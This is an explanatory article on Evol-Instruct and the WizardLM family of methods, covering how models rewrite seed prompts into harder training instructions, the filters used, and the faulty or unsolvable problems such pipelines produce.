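# Evol-Instruct and the WizardLM methods: making harder training prompts with stronger language models

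## Instruction tuning and where its training prompts come from

Evol-Instruct is a method for making training data for language models. A strong model rewrites an existing instruction, called the seed, into a harder one and answers it, and a weaker model then trains on the resulting pairs. The model that writes the answers is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun et al., 2024), a paper from Microsoft and Peking University, introduced the method and a model also named WizardLM. In the original version, ChatGPT did both the rewriting and the answering, and the student was LLaMA, whose weights Meta had released to researchers in early 2023.

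The WizardLM paper introduced Evol-Instruct to address a perceived shortage of difficult prompts for instruction tuning, one stage of a model's training.

### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model starts with pretraining. It works through a very large body of text and at each position predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters Θ so as to raise the sum

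$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where u_i is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens in view. No human has to label anything, which is why pretraining can run on trillions of tokens. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, calls the product a base model and describes it as generally unsuited to practical use.

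Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Models trained only on the first objective therefore struggle with the second. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave plain instructions to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, and it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point.

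Instruction tuning closes the gap with further training on pairs of an instruction and a good answer. Wang and colleagues split each pair into three fields: an instruction ("write an essay about the following topic"), an optional input ("school safety") and an output (the essay). The boundary between instruction and input is loose, since "write an essay about school safety" makes the same request with no input. Xu and colleagues ignore this distinction, so "prompt" below means everything the model receives before it answers.

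The arithmetic barely changes from pretraining. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training now raises

$$\sum_j \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}; \Theta)$$

and the sum runs over the answer only. Wang and colleagues set the weight on the prompt's own tokens to zero, and the makers of the chatbot Vicuna likewise counted only the chatbot's side of each conversation. The student gets no practice at writing prompts. A prompt decides what the answer has to be about and how much work it has to contain, but the text that the student learns to produce is the answer.

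### Where prompts came from in early 2023

Academic datasets were the oldest source. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis and wrote ten templates for each, which turned the examples into requests in ordinary English. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a movie review instead of asking whether a review was positive. The answers came from the datasets. They then tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture and tested it on types of task held out of training. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model's prompt included worked examples. Versions trained on the same data without natural-language instructions did substantially worse. Tuning hurt performance on unseen tasks for models of 8 billion parameters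 and below, so it is a little surprising that students of 7 and 13 billion parameters became the standard test bed for instruction tuning two years later.

These collections cover many tasks but word them in few ways. Xu and colleagues complain that all the samples in a dataset share a handful of instructions, and that each instruction usually covers a single task, whereas people often ask for several things at once. Real users' requests also differed from the tasks in these collections. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models, 45.6 percent were requests for writing and 11.2 percent were for brainstorming. Classification, which is common in academic datasets, made up 3.5 percent.

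To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test. They wrote the answers to the roughly 13,000 prompts used in the instruction-tuning stage. Customers had typed some of these prompts into OpenAI's web interface, and the contractors wrote others. The contractors had to write the earliest prompts because people seldom sent the raw GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. They made up arbitrary tasks, tasks with a few worked examples, and tasks based on the uses customers had described when they applied for access.

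On OpenAI's own mix of customer prompts, GPT-3 did better when trained on the contractors' answers than on academic datasets. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's collection and on T0, a similar one, and had the contractors compare the results with a baseline, the GPT-3 trained on their own answers. The contractors preferred the FLAN version 29.8 percent of the time and the T0 version 26.8 percent. The baseline had some advantage because it had trained on the same kind of prompts as those in the test. The finished InstructGPT won 73.4 percent of its comparisons with the same baseline, but it had also gone through a further stage of reinforcement learning, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

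Nobody outside OpenAI had a stream of customers to draw on for prompts. ShareGPT, a website where people published their conversations with ChatGPT, offered a substitute. An academic group with members from Berkeley, Stanford and three other institutions collected about 70,000 of those conversations, filtered out some poor or inappropriate ones, and tuned LLaMA on the rest. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the resulting model, put the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter version at around $300. The group did not plan to release the dataset.

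The last source was the models themselves. Self-Instruct, by Wang and colleagues, begins with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote by hand. At each step, the program draws eight instructions from a pool, six human-written and two from earlier rounds, and shows them to GPT-3 as examples. GPT-3 writes new instructions, then an input and an output for each. A filter admits a new instruction only if its overlap with every instruction already in the pool is below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-output examples, and Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on this data. Its ROUGE-L score against reference answers on a large set of unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT.

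One author checked a random sample of 200 examples generated by GPT-3. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of them, but the output was a correct and acceptable response in only 58 percent.

An obvious remedy was to use a stronger model. At Stanford in March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) did this in *Alpaca*. They started from the same 175 seeds, simplified the procedure, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a later, instruction-tuned model, to write both the instructions and the answers. They generated 52,000 pairs for less than $500 and tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for under $100 more. Five team members then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's in a blind test, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The test was small and its prompts were fairly easy. The Vicuna team later remarked that good chatbots could answer these prompts so well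 that people struggled to see a difference.

### Who wrote the prompt and who wrote the answer

People often sort these datasets into "human" and "synthetic". A training pair has two parts, though, and the parts can have different authors.

| Training set | Author of the prompts | Author of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | researchers, with templates over existing datasets | the existing datasets |
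| InstructGPT (tuning stage) | OpenAI's customers and contractors | contractors |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT's users, by way of ShareGPT | ChatGPT |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, from 175 human seeds | GPT-3 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from the same 175 seeds | text-davinci-003 |
| WizardLM | ChatGPT, from Alpaca's instructions | ChatGPT |

The abstract of *WizardLM* accurately describes Vicuna as trained on "human-created instructions", but people wrote only the prompts, not the answers. Comparing WizardLM with Vicuna therefore tests prompts evolved by a model against prompts written by people, with ChatGPT answering both. The comparison doesn't show how either dataset compares with data like InstructGPT's, where people also wrote the answers.

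The teacher model's answers visibly affect how the student model replies. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's replies were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to the short outputs of text-davinci-003. This influence makes early comparisons between models harder to interpret. LMSYS reported that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Vicuna to Alpaca on more than 90 percent of 80 questions. Vicuna had both human prompts and a better teacher, so that result alone can't show how much each contributed.

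Xu and colleagues addressed most of this difficulty in their comparison. They replaced Alpaca's original answers with new ones from ChatGPT. To match the size of Vicuna's data, they extended Alpaca's 52,000 instructions to 70,000 and randomly sampled 70,000 instruction-answer pairs from their own evolved set of 250,000. All three student models started from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, so on paper they differ only in their training prompts.

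Matching the datasets by number of items leaves some differences. Vicuna's 70,000 items are conversations, many with several questions and answers, so equal counts do not mean equal amounts of text. LMSYS described Vicuna's dataset as 40 times larger than the original Alpaca's, even though it had only about a third more entries. ShareGPT's users also chose which conversations to publish, and presumably favoured the ones that had gone well. ChatGPT's answers to the evolved prompts went through some automatic checks, but nobody selected the good ones.

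### The shortage of hard prompts

One of Xu and colleagues' two objections to human-written prompts was that paying people to write instructions and answers in quantity is slow and expensive. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) still lists the price and scarcity of expert-written data among the main reasons for having models generate their own.

The other objection was that people mostly write easy prompts. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the difficulty of prompts from ShareGPT, and it rated most of them easy or moderate. They blame fatigue, since annotators cannot concentrate long enough to write many difficult prompts in a row. The earlier 2023 text of *WizardLM* adds that few annotators are experts and that complex instructions take a lot of mental effort to write.

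The evidence that the prompts are mostly easy is more convincing than the explanation that their writers got tired. A language model rated the difficulty, and Xu and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with those of GPT-4 and human raters. But the fatigue explanation is about paid annotators, and ShareGPT's prompts came from people asking ChatGPT for whatever they needed. If those prompts are mostly easy, that may just be what people want from a chatbot. In that case, a harder training set deliberately departs from ordinary use, and researchers need to show that the departure helps.

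Self-Instruct has no step that makes instructions harder. GPT-3 imitates the examples it sees, and the instructions it generated averaged 16 words. Xu and colleagues present control over difficulty as Evol-Instruct's main advance over Alpaca's way of generating prompts. The model that rewrites the instructions, called the evolver, makes each one gradually harder over several rounds.

### The Wizard papers and the tests they used

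Five papers appeared within about fifteen months. Can Xu posted the first version of *WizardLM* on 24 April 2023, and it was presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. In June 2023, Luo, Xu and colleagues (*WizardCoder*, 2024) adapted the method to programming problems. WizardMath followed in August 2023 and added reward models, which score instructions and individual steps of reasoning. In June 2024, Auto Evol-Instruct used a language model to design the rewriting prompts. In July 2024, Arena Learning used contests between models, judged by another model, to decide which data a student model should train on.

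The same few tests recur throughout this work. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. The model writes one short function for each, and a program runs it against hidden checks. MBPP is similar, with about a thousand simple Python tasks. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school arithmetic word problems, and MATH has harder problems from high-school competitions. Results on these four tests are usually reported as pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt. In MT-Bench, a chatbot answers 80 two-part questions and GPT-4 grades the replies out of ten. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model, and the score is how often the chatbot wins.

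These tests are now largely saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the top for anyone to distinguish between them using the results. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same saturation on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two question-answering tests that Xu and colleagues also used, and report expert-level pass rates in mathematics and science for the newest reasoning models. The 13-billion-parameter WizardLM solved 24 percent of HumanEval and 37 percent of GSM8K, compared with 48 and 81 percent for ChatGPT at the time. Those scores are outdated as a measure of what models can do, but they are still useful evidence about a training method when two models started from the same base model and trained on different prompts.

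## How Evol-Instruct rewrites a seed instruction

Evol-Instruct starts from a dataset that already exists, which *WizardLM* writes as

$$D^{(0)} = \left\{\left(I_k^{(0)}, R_k^{(0)}\right)\right\}, \quad 1 \le k \le N$$

Here I_k is the k-th instruction, R_k is the answer to it, and N is the number of pairs. Xu and colleagues used Alpaca's instructions, so N was 52,000. In each round, ChatGPT turns D(t) into D(t+1) by rewriting each instruction I(t) as a new instruction I(t+1) and then writing an answer R(t+1) to it. M rounds produce M evolved datasets, D(1) to D(M). For WizardLM, M was 4.

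When ChatGPT rewrites an instruction, it is given the old instruction but not its answer. Each new answer is therefore written from scratch, but a fault in an instruction can carry over into every later round.

### One round

For each instruction, a round goes like this:

1. The program draws one of six rewriting prompts at random, each with a probability of one in six.
2. It puts the instruction into that prompt and sends the whole text to ChatGPT, which returns a new instruction.
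3. It sends the new instruction back to ChatGPT with nothing added and keeps the reply as the answer.
4. It checks the new pair against four elimination rules. If the pair passes, the new instruction joins the pool and the next round starts from it. If the pair fails, the old instruction returns to the pool unchanged and gets another random draw in the next round.

Evol-Instruct only loosely resembles an evolutionary algorithm, although Xu and colleagues call it one. Evolutionary algorithms usually score their candidates and generate new ones from the best, whereas Evol-Instruct generates new instructions from every one that passes the four rules. No step measures whether a new instruction is harder than its parent. ChatGPT did rate the difficulty of the finished instructions, and the average rose from 3.0 out of 10 for Alpaca's seeds to 7.1 for the fourth round, but these ratings did not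 affect which instructions went into the data.

### The six rewriting prompts

Five of the prompts are for in-depth evolving, which makes an instruction harder. The sixth is for in-breadth evolving, which uses the instruction as inspiration for a new one.

| Operation | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Add constraints | one more constraint or requirement |
| Deepen | a deeper and broader question, if the instruction asks about some issue |
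| Concretize | specific concepts in place of general ones |
| Add reasoning steps | an explicit demand for several steps of reasoning, if a little simple thinking would solve the original |
| Complicate the input | data in a given format, such as XML or a database table, for the instruction to work on |
| In-breadth | a brand-new instruction in the same domain, rarer than the original but similar in length and difficulty |

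The first four prompts are identical except for the sentence that names the operation. Each gives ChatGPT the role of "Prompt Rewriter" and the task of making the instruction more complex, so that it is "a bit harder to handle" for famous AI systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new version must be reasonable, and people must be able to understand and respond to it. ChatGPT must preserve any table, code or other input, and it may add only 10 to 20 words. It also must not use the phrases "given prompt" and "rewritten prompt" in its text.

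The prompt for complicating the input instead gives ChatGPT five completed rewrites as examples, which add XML, a database table, Python code, a web page's code and a shell command, and leaves a sixth, with JSON data, for it to finish. In the shell example, the request "Shell scp file" becomes a question from someone who wants to copy a file from a remote server but can reach only port 80. The question includes the command they tried and the error it gave. This prompt has no word limit because one would be impractical when the added data may run to dozens of lines.

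Xu and colleagues asked for "a bit harder" because they feared that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would hurt the student's ability to generalize. They limited each rewrite to 10 to 20 added words for the same reason, so an instruction should grow by at most 80 words in four rounds, not counting data added by the input prompt. Because the pool keeps the result of each round, small steps also give the finished dataset a range of difficulty.

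The word limit is only an instruction to the model, though, and none of the elimination rules enforces it. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same limit in its own rewriting prompt and includes some of the failures. In one, a story about a man called Hawkeye on an electric bike grew from 97 words to 164 with the addition of a broken battery, a toll road, a detour and a thunderstorm warning, and neither version contains a question. Unless the two versions are several rounds apart, the rewrite added more than three times as many words as the limit allows.

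The random draw also doesn't depend on the instruction's subject, so a request for a limerick is as likely to get the reasoning prompt as a physics problem is. The prompts for deepening and for adding reasoning steps both contain an "if", but neither includes directions for ChatGPT when the condition doesn't hold.

With a one-in-six chance per round, about 52 percent of seeds (1 − (5/6)⁴) will get the in-breadth prompt at least once in four rounds if every rewrite succeeds. Later rounds then build on the new topic. So a fourth-round instruction has usually been hardened fewer than four times. The average is 3.3 in-depth steps, and for about half the seeds, some of those steps applied to a different question from the original.

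### The elimination rules

A rewrite fails if any of these holds:

1. The new instruction adds no information to the old one. ChatGPT decides this. A separate prompt shows it both instructions and asks whether they have the same constraints and requirements and the same depth and breadth, and it must reply "Equal" or "Not Equal".
2. The answer contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words. Xu and colleagues had noticed that such answers often mean that the model is struggling with the instruction.
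3. The answer consists only of punctuation and stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".
4. The new instruction has obviously copied wording from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

The third and fourth rules catch obvious breakdowns. The first catches rewrites that change nothing of substance, but it doesn't establish that the new instruction is harder, because an easier one is also "Not Equal". Zeng and colleagues give an example from their own prompt. The original instruction asks how much Marcus will save on a pair of discounted shoes. The rewrite works out the saving itself, ends with "Marcus will buy the shoes", and asks for nothing. An accurate judge would call the two unequal, so the rewrite would pass the first rule.

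None of the four rules tests whether an instruction makes sense or whether its answer is right. The rewriting prompts call for a reasonable instruction that people can answer, but the program cannot check whether the model produced one.

### How much data came out

Xu and colleagues give the total number of requests to ChatGPT as 52,000 × 4 × 3, or 624,000. The 4 is the number of rounds. They don't say what the 3 requests are, but Zeng and colleagues, in estimating the method's cost, count one call for rewriting the instruction and one for answering it. The third is presumably the equality check.

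The result was about 250,000 instructions, including the 52,000 seeds, which Xu and colleagues merged and shuffled with the output of the four rounds. With 52,000 attempts per round, about 198,000 of the 208,000 rewrites succeeded. This suggests that the elimination rules rejected only about 5 percent of what ChatGPT wrote, though the share could be from about 2 to 7 percent because 250,000 is a rounded number.

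WizardLM's training sample of 70,000 pairs came from this merged set. If seeds make up about a fifth of the set, the sample should contain around 14,600 of Alpaca's instructions unchanged. Training the 13-billion-parameter WizardLM took three passes over the sample and 140 hours on eight V100 graphics processors.

### From "1+1=?" to the speed of light

*WizardLM* illustrates the method with a tree of eleven instructions that all descend from "1+1=?". It doesn't print ChatGPT's answers to them.

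One of the good rewrites is the question "In what situation does 1+1 not equal 2?" It is only a few words longer than the seed, and it has real answers. In binary, 1+1 is written 10, and in arithmetic modulo 2, where only remainders after division by 2 count, it equals 0. A student model trained on a good answer learns to explain something about number systems, whereas the seed would only have taught it to write "2".

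Another instruction evolved from the same seed is to find x if x³ + 2x + 3 = 7. This problem is also well posed. The left side always rises as x rises, so there is exactly one real solution, about 1.18. That solution is irrational, so guessing whole numbers or fractions won't find it. The problem is a much larger step up from "1+1=?" than "a bit harder" suggests.

The smallest change turns 1+1 into a question about how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and receive a banana. This change appears to come from the concretizing prompt. It makes the instruction more specific but adds almost no difficulty, because the sum is still 1+1.

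An in-breadth step then moves from arithmetic to a new question about the speed of light in a vacuum. One rewrite of that question is about how people measure and define the speed. This deepens the question well, because the definition of the metre now depends on the speed of light. Another rewrite includes a table with blanks for the speed in air, water and glass.

Three of the eleven are faulty:

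- "How to prove 1 + 1 = 2 in the Goldbach Conjecture?" Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The equation 1+1=2 isn't a case of it, because 2 is too small and 1 isn't a prime. ChatGPT may have picked up a shorthand in which "1+1" stands for the conjecture itself (one prime plus one prime). On that reading, the instruction asks for a proof that no mathematician had in 2023.
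- "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?" Sound needs a medium to travel through. It has no speed in a vacuum, so the ratio doesn't exist.
- A few lines of Python set x to a random whole number from 1 to 10 and then ask for the value of a formula in x. There is no single value to give. The formula also uses the symbol ^ for a power, which is not what the symbol means in Python.

Xu and colleagues picked these examples to explain the operations and may have edited them, so three out of eleven is not an estimate of the error rate in the real data. But the faults were evidently easy to overlook, since they appear in examples chosen for display.

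All three would pass the first, third and fourth elimination rules, because each differs in substance from its parent, ChatGPT would have replied with more than punctuation, and none copies the rewriting prompt. Only the second rule, about "sorry", could still eliminate them.

### What the "sorry" rule keeps

The program that filters responses can keep a wrong answer and discard a correct one. Suppose ChatGPT is asked how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum. If it divides the speed of light by the speed of sound in air and reports a factor of about 870,000, the program keeps this wrong answer. If it correctly replies, "I'm sorry, but sound cannot travel through a vacuum, so the comparison has no answer," the program discards the reply because it is short and contains the word "sorry".

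The rule removes prompts that the teacher visibly cannot handle and keeps those where it fails without showing it. A little arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Let a be the share of answers that are short apologies and w the share that are confident and wrong. After the filter, the wrong answers make up

$$\frac{w}{1-a}$$

of what remains. The whole filter rejected about 5 percent of rewrites, so a can't be much larger than that. If w were 20 percent, the share of wrong answers would go from 20 to 21 percent. The filter makes the confident errors very slightly more concentrated, and mostly it just leaves them alone.

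This problem probably gets worse with each round. The rewriting prompt asks ChatGPT to make instructions harder for ChatGPT, which then has to answer them. Each round should push more instructions towards the limit of what ChatGPT can do, where both apologies and confident mistakes become more common, but the rule acts only on the apologies.

The absence of "sorry" from a reply is also weak evidence that the question made sense. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) notes that language models often fail to detect the inconsistency in flawed or ill-posed questions. A model that does notice a problem may still reply without using the word "sorry". The first version of *WizardLM* includes a reply from the Alpaca model that begins by saying that, as an AI language model, it cannot write code. That reply doesn't contain "sorry" and is well over 80 words long, so it would have passed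 both checks.

Zeng and colleagues give several cases of instructions that broke in ways the original rules would miss. One seed asks why the sun appears red at sunset. The rewrite turned the question into a statement about the scattering of light, and the model thanked the user for the information and asked whether it could do anything with it. A student trained on this pair would learn to respond to factual statements in the same way. Another seed asks for a classification of "dog, cat, ant". The rewrite specifies seven categories and seven criteria but omits the three animals. But in this case the model briefly apologized and asked for the list, so the "sorry" rule would have caught the failure.

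Faults can also build up from round to round. Zeng and colleagues give an example problem about a restaurant's order in which chicken costs 3 per kilogram in one sentence and $2 per kilogram in another. GPT-4, which they used to diagnose failures, attributed the contradiction to the latest rewrite, but both prices already appear in the version labeled as the original. The evolver kept the contradiction and added a "high-end restaurant" and an equation. If each round spoiled 5 percent of the sound instructions and repaired none, nearly a fifth of them would be faulty after four rounds.

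### Later counts of faulty instructions

Xu and colleagues didn't report how many of their instructions are contradictory or unanswerable. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 look for faults in 200 rewritten arithmetic problems, but they listed the kinds of fault without reporting how often each occurred. Later researchers have counted faults in the output of related methods, and their counts give a rough idea of how common such faults are.

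The method closest to Evol-Instruct comes from Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*. They took seeds from Alpaca and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used language models to add requirements to them. Strong models such as DeepSeek R1 then wrote the answers. Qin and colleagues discarded every pair whose answer broke a requirement, then removed pairs with other faults, such as instructions that were too convoluted to understand or that contradicted themselves. Less than 10 percent of the material remained, whereas about 95 percent passed WizardLM's rules. The lower figure reflects every kind of fault, including answers that were too long or in the wrong language, so it is only weak evidence of how common contradictions were.

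Odd instructions can still pass those checks. Qin and colleagues print a sample from their data that asks for an essay on learning to code, with a game as the final product, but forbids the word "game" in the response.

Requirements seem to conflict more as they accumulate. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) attached between two and ten instructions to each query and measured how much pairs of them conflicted. The average conflict score rose with the number of instructions, even though the dataset already excluded pairs that directly contradicted each other. The original Evol-Instruct has limited exposure to this problem because an instruction has only about a 13 percent chance of getting the add-constraints prompt more than once in four rounds, although the other in-depth prompts can also add conditions.

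*RV-Syn* (2025) gives more exact counts for mathematics, based on 1,000 problems from each of several training sets. It found inconsistent or conflicting conditions in 0.6 percent of the problems from Numina-Math, a collection with many human-written problems. The share was 0.9 to 5.6 percent in four earlier sets built with language models, none of which was made with Evol-Instruct. Solution errors were more common in all of them, at 4.9 to 10.6 percent.

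*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap. It tested three methods that use language models to reword benchmark problems so that a model can't answer them from memory. Of the rewritten MATH problems, 2 to 6 percent had no sensible solution and 13 to 20 percent had a wrong reference answer. For the easier GSM8K benchmark, the ranges were 1 to 3 percent and 5 to 13 percent. These methods try to preserve a problem's difficulty. A method that deliberately raises it could well produce more of both errors, particularly with the ChatGPT of early 2023.

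Better models and an explicit check can bring the number of unsolvable problems close to zero. In *Code2Math* (2026), AI agents evolved mathematics problems into harder ones, an internal verifier screened the results, and an outside judge then checked whether the problems that passed were solvable. The judge certified 74 of the 90 problems from the weakest evolving model as solvable, and all 98 from Gemini 3 Pro.

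Checking also has a selection effect. Zhou and colleagues had a program search for a formal proof of each answer and kept only the problems for which it found one. Every problem they kept was well defined and had a correct answer, but they obtained usable rewrites for only 88 percent of GSM8K and 59 percent of MATH. They left out the harder competition problems of AIME and Omni-MATH because the program so rarely found a proof.

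## Evolving programming and mathematics problems

WizardCoder adapts Evol-Instruct to programming, and WizardMath adapts it to mathematics. Unlike most chat replies, a program can be run on test cases, and the final answer to a mathematics problem can be compared with a known result. Both papers substantially rewrite the evolving prompts but make surprisingly little use of these checks.

### Five ways to harden a programming problem

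Luo and colleagues started from Code Alpaca, about 20,000 programming instructions that a language model had written by the Self-Instruct method. They dropped three of WizardLM's six operations (deepening, complicating the input and in-breadth evolving) and put the others into one short template. It asks ChatGPT to make a programming question "a bit" harder and suggests one of five methods:

- Add new constraints, in about ten extra words.
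- Replace a common requirement with a rarer and more specific one.
- Add reasoning steps, if the problem takes only a few.
- Supply a piece of erroneous code as a reference, to mislead whoever answers.
- Set stricter limits on running time or memory, but not often.

The last two, misleading reference code and time limits, are new. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the misleading reference might start its running maximum at 0, which fails when every number in the list is negative. A good answer has to avoid this mistake as well as write the function. For a time limit, suppose the problem is to find out whether any two numbers in a list add up to a target. Comparing every pair takes about n²/2 comparisons for n numbers. If the running time may grow only in proportion to n, the answer has to store the numbers it has already seen in a hash table instead.

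The request to use time and memory limits sparingly can't have much effect, because ChatGPT processes one problem at a time and has no record of how it changed the others.

Luo and colleagues print three problems with all their rewrites, and none contains misleading code or a complexity limit. One begins as a MongoDB query for all documents in the category "clothes". The first round excludes the brand Nike, the second adds a price range, and the third adds two colours, a sort order and a limit of ten results. The query gets longer, but each condition is about as easy to write as the one before. Another begins as a request for a Java class that stores students and their courses. By the third round, it has become a library system with check-outs, reading-time statistics and error handling, so topics can drift even without an in-breadth prompt.

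### When to stop, and what WizardCoder scored

After each round, Luo and colleagues merged the seeds with everything evolved so far, trained a fresh copy of the student on the merged set and measured its pass@1. They stopped when the score fell and kept the best model. The merged set grew from 20,000 items to about 38,000, 58,000, 78,000 and 98,000 over four rounds. The score peaked after the third round, so WizardCoder's training set has roughly 78,000 items. They trained every model for 200 steps of 512 examples, which is about 1.3 passes over the 78,000-item set.

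In the June 2023 text, HumanEval scores determined when to stop, and the headline result was also a HumanEval score. The later text instead uses 400 problems from the training and development parts of MBPP. Scores on both tests were highest in the third round, so the correction didn't change the choice. The earlier procedure was still poor, because HumanEval is so small that a score near 57 percent has a standard error of almost 4 points, and the best of four such scores will tend to be inflated by luck.

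The 15-billion-parameter student, WizardCoder, started from StarCoder, an open code model that solved 33.6 percent of HumanEval, and solved 57.3 percent after training. A 34-billion-parameter version, trained from the Python edition of Meta's Code Llama, improved from 53.7 to 71.5 percent. These figures are averages over many sampled answers. When the two WizardCoder models gave only their single most likely answer, they scored 59.8 and 73.2 percent. Both pairs of WizardCoder scores are cited.

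Evolution accounts for only part of the gain, since StarCoder had no instruction tuning and training on the unevolved seeds alone brought it to about 46 percent. The improvement was also smaller on other tests. WizardCoder gained 8.2 points on MBPP, from 43.6 to 51.8. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, it gained 3.2 points when it wrote code from the preceding context and 7.4 when it filled a gap in existing code. Its score for completing scikit-learn code fell from 29.5 to 24.9. But it improved in all eight non-Python languages that Luo and colleagues tested, by 5 points in Rust to 18 in R.

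### OSS-Instruct and problems grounded in real code

All of WizardCoder's problems come from seeds that a language model made up. OSS-Instruct, the method behind the Magicoder models of December 2023, starts from code that people wrote. A program takes between one and fifteen consecutive lines from an open-source file and gives them to GPT-3.5, which invents a self-contained problem inspired by the snippet and then solves it. The snippet needn't be complete or appear in the problem. A few lines that open a network connection might lead to a problem about retrying failed requests. Real code varies far more than a model's own ideas for exercises, and the developers wanted to reduce the bias in data that a model invents. OSS-Instruct has no step that makes the problems harder.

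OSS-Instruct produced 75,000 problems with solutions. Magicoder's developers then trained the same models further on about 110,000 evolved problems from an open imitation of WizardCoder's data, and named the result MagicoderS. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model's HumanEval score rose from 37.8 percent to 60.4 percent with OSS-Instruct and to 70.7 percent with both. The two methods seem to complement each other, but the extra ten points may also come from the second stage more than doubling the data, or from GPT-4 writing most of its answers, whereas GPT-3.5 had written OSS-Instruct's.

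Newer student models gain less from OSS-Instruct. In *CodeEvo*, Sun, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, on the 75,000 problems. It scored lower on LiveCodeBench, a harder test with competition problems, than it did without this training. This is probably because the model could already write better solutions than GPT-3.5 had.

OSS-Instruct also needs snippets that show how people use the code. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*, tested it on four codebases published in March 2025 or later, for which almost no such snippets exist. With OSS-Instruct, student models with 8 and 14 billion parameters solved 9.5 and 12.4 percent of the test problems. They solved 31.5 and 38.5 percent with the researchers' own method, which builds problems from the codebase's structure and its maintainers' tests.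 That method also further pretrains the students on the source code, so better problems don't explain the whole gap.

### Evolving mathematics problems up and down

WizardMath starts with the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, about 7,500 from each. People wrote these problems, and all of them have known answers. In the current version of the method, GPT-4 evolves them through three upward rounds, which make the problems harder, and two downward rounds, which make them easier or replace them with easier problems on another topic.

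WizardLM had no downward step to make problems easier. One reason to add one is that many seed problems are already too hard for the student model. Mistral-7B, one of the base models, solved only 12.9 percent of MATH before tuning. Training on both the easier and the harder evolved problems worked better than training on either set alone.

The rewriting prompt is also more elaborate than WizardLM's. For a downward step, GPT-4 first lists the parts of the problem that it could change, such as variables, conditions and participants. It then plans changes to at least three of them, writes the new problem, reviews it for anything unreasonable, and gives a final version. The limit of 20 extra words is the same as in WizardLM. The final training set has 418,000 pairs. One rewrite per seed per round would have given only 75,000 new problems, so GPT-4 must have rewritten each seed several times in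 every round.

The review step doesn't catch everything, to judge from the dozen rewrites that WizardMath's developers print as examples:

- A snake is 10 feet long and its head is a tenth of that. The rewrite replaces the tenth with "a certain fraction" and the 10 feet with an unspecified whole number, then asks for the length of the head. Nobody can give a number.
- Ken's cycling speed depends on the weather. In the rewritten problem, it rains 4 times in a week, snows 3 times and is sunny twice, although he cycles once a day and a week has only seven days.
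- One seed asks for the smallest positive integer whose cube ends in 888. The answer is 192. The rewrite adds the condition that the number be divisible by 3, which 192 already is, so the harder problem has the same solution.
- Another seed asks for the remainder when 2 × 12 × 22 × … × 92 is divided by 5. The rewrite expresses the product as a formula but starts it at 12, leaving out the factor 2. The remainder changes from 4 to 2.

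The last rewrite is still a sound problem, and a student could learn from a correct solution to it, but the seed problem's answer is now wrong. Evolving a problem usually makes its known answer unusable, even when the change looks cosmetic.

### A reward for the problem and a reward for each step

WizardMath is trained first with ordinary supervised instruction tuning and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the student model writes its own solutions, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes solutions with high rewards more likely. Two reward models supply the rewards.

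The instruction reward model scores a problem q without looking at any solution. To make its training data, GPT-4 ranks a seed and four evolved versions of it by how clearly they are defined and how difficult they are. For each pair in which GPT-4 put problem j above problem k, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRM}} = -\log \sigma\left(r^q_j - r^q_k - m\right)$$

where r^q is the score, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and m is a margin. The loss is small when the better problem's score exceeds the other's by comfortably more than m.

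Clarity and difficulty can conflict, and a single ranking has to weigh one against the other. One of the printed rankings includes a problem about someone who reads 6 to 8 novels a month but also 1 to 2 a day, in a year that "may have 12 or 13 months due to a leap year". GPT-4 describes the problem as complex but not as clear as it could be, and ranks it third out of six. A clear question about how many metres James sprints in a week comes fourth.

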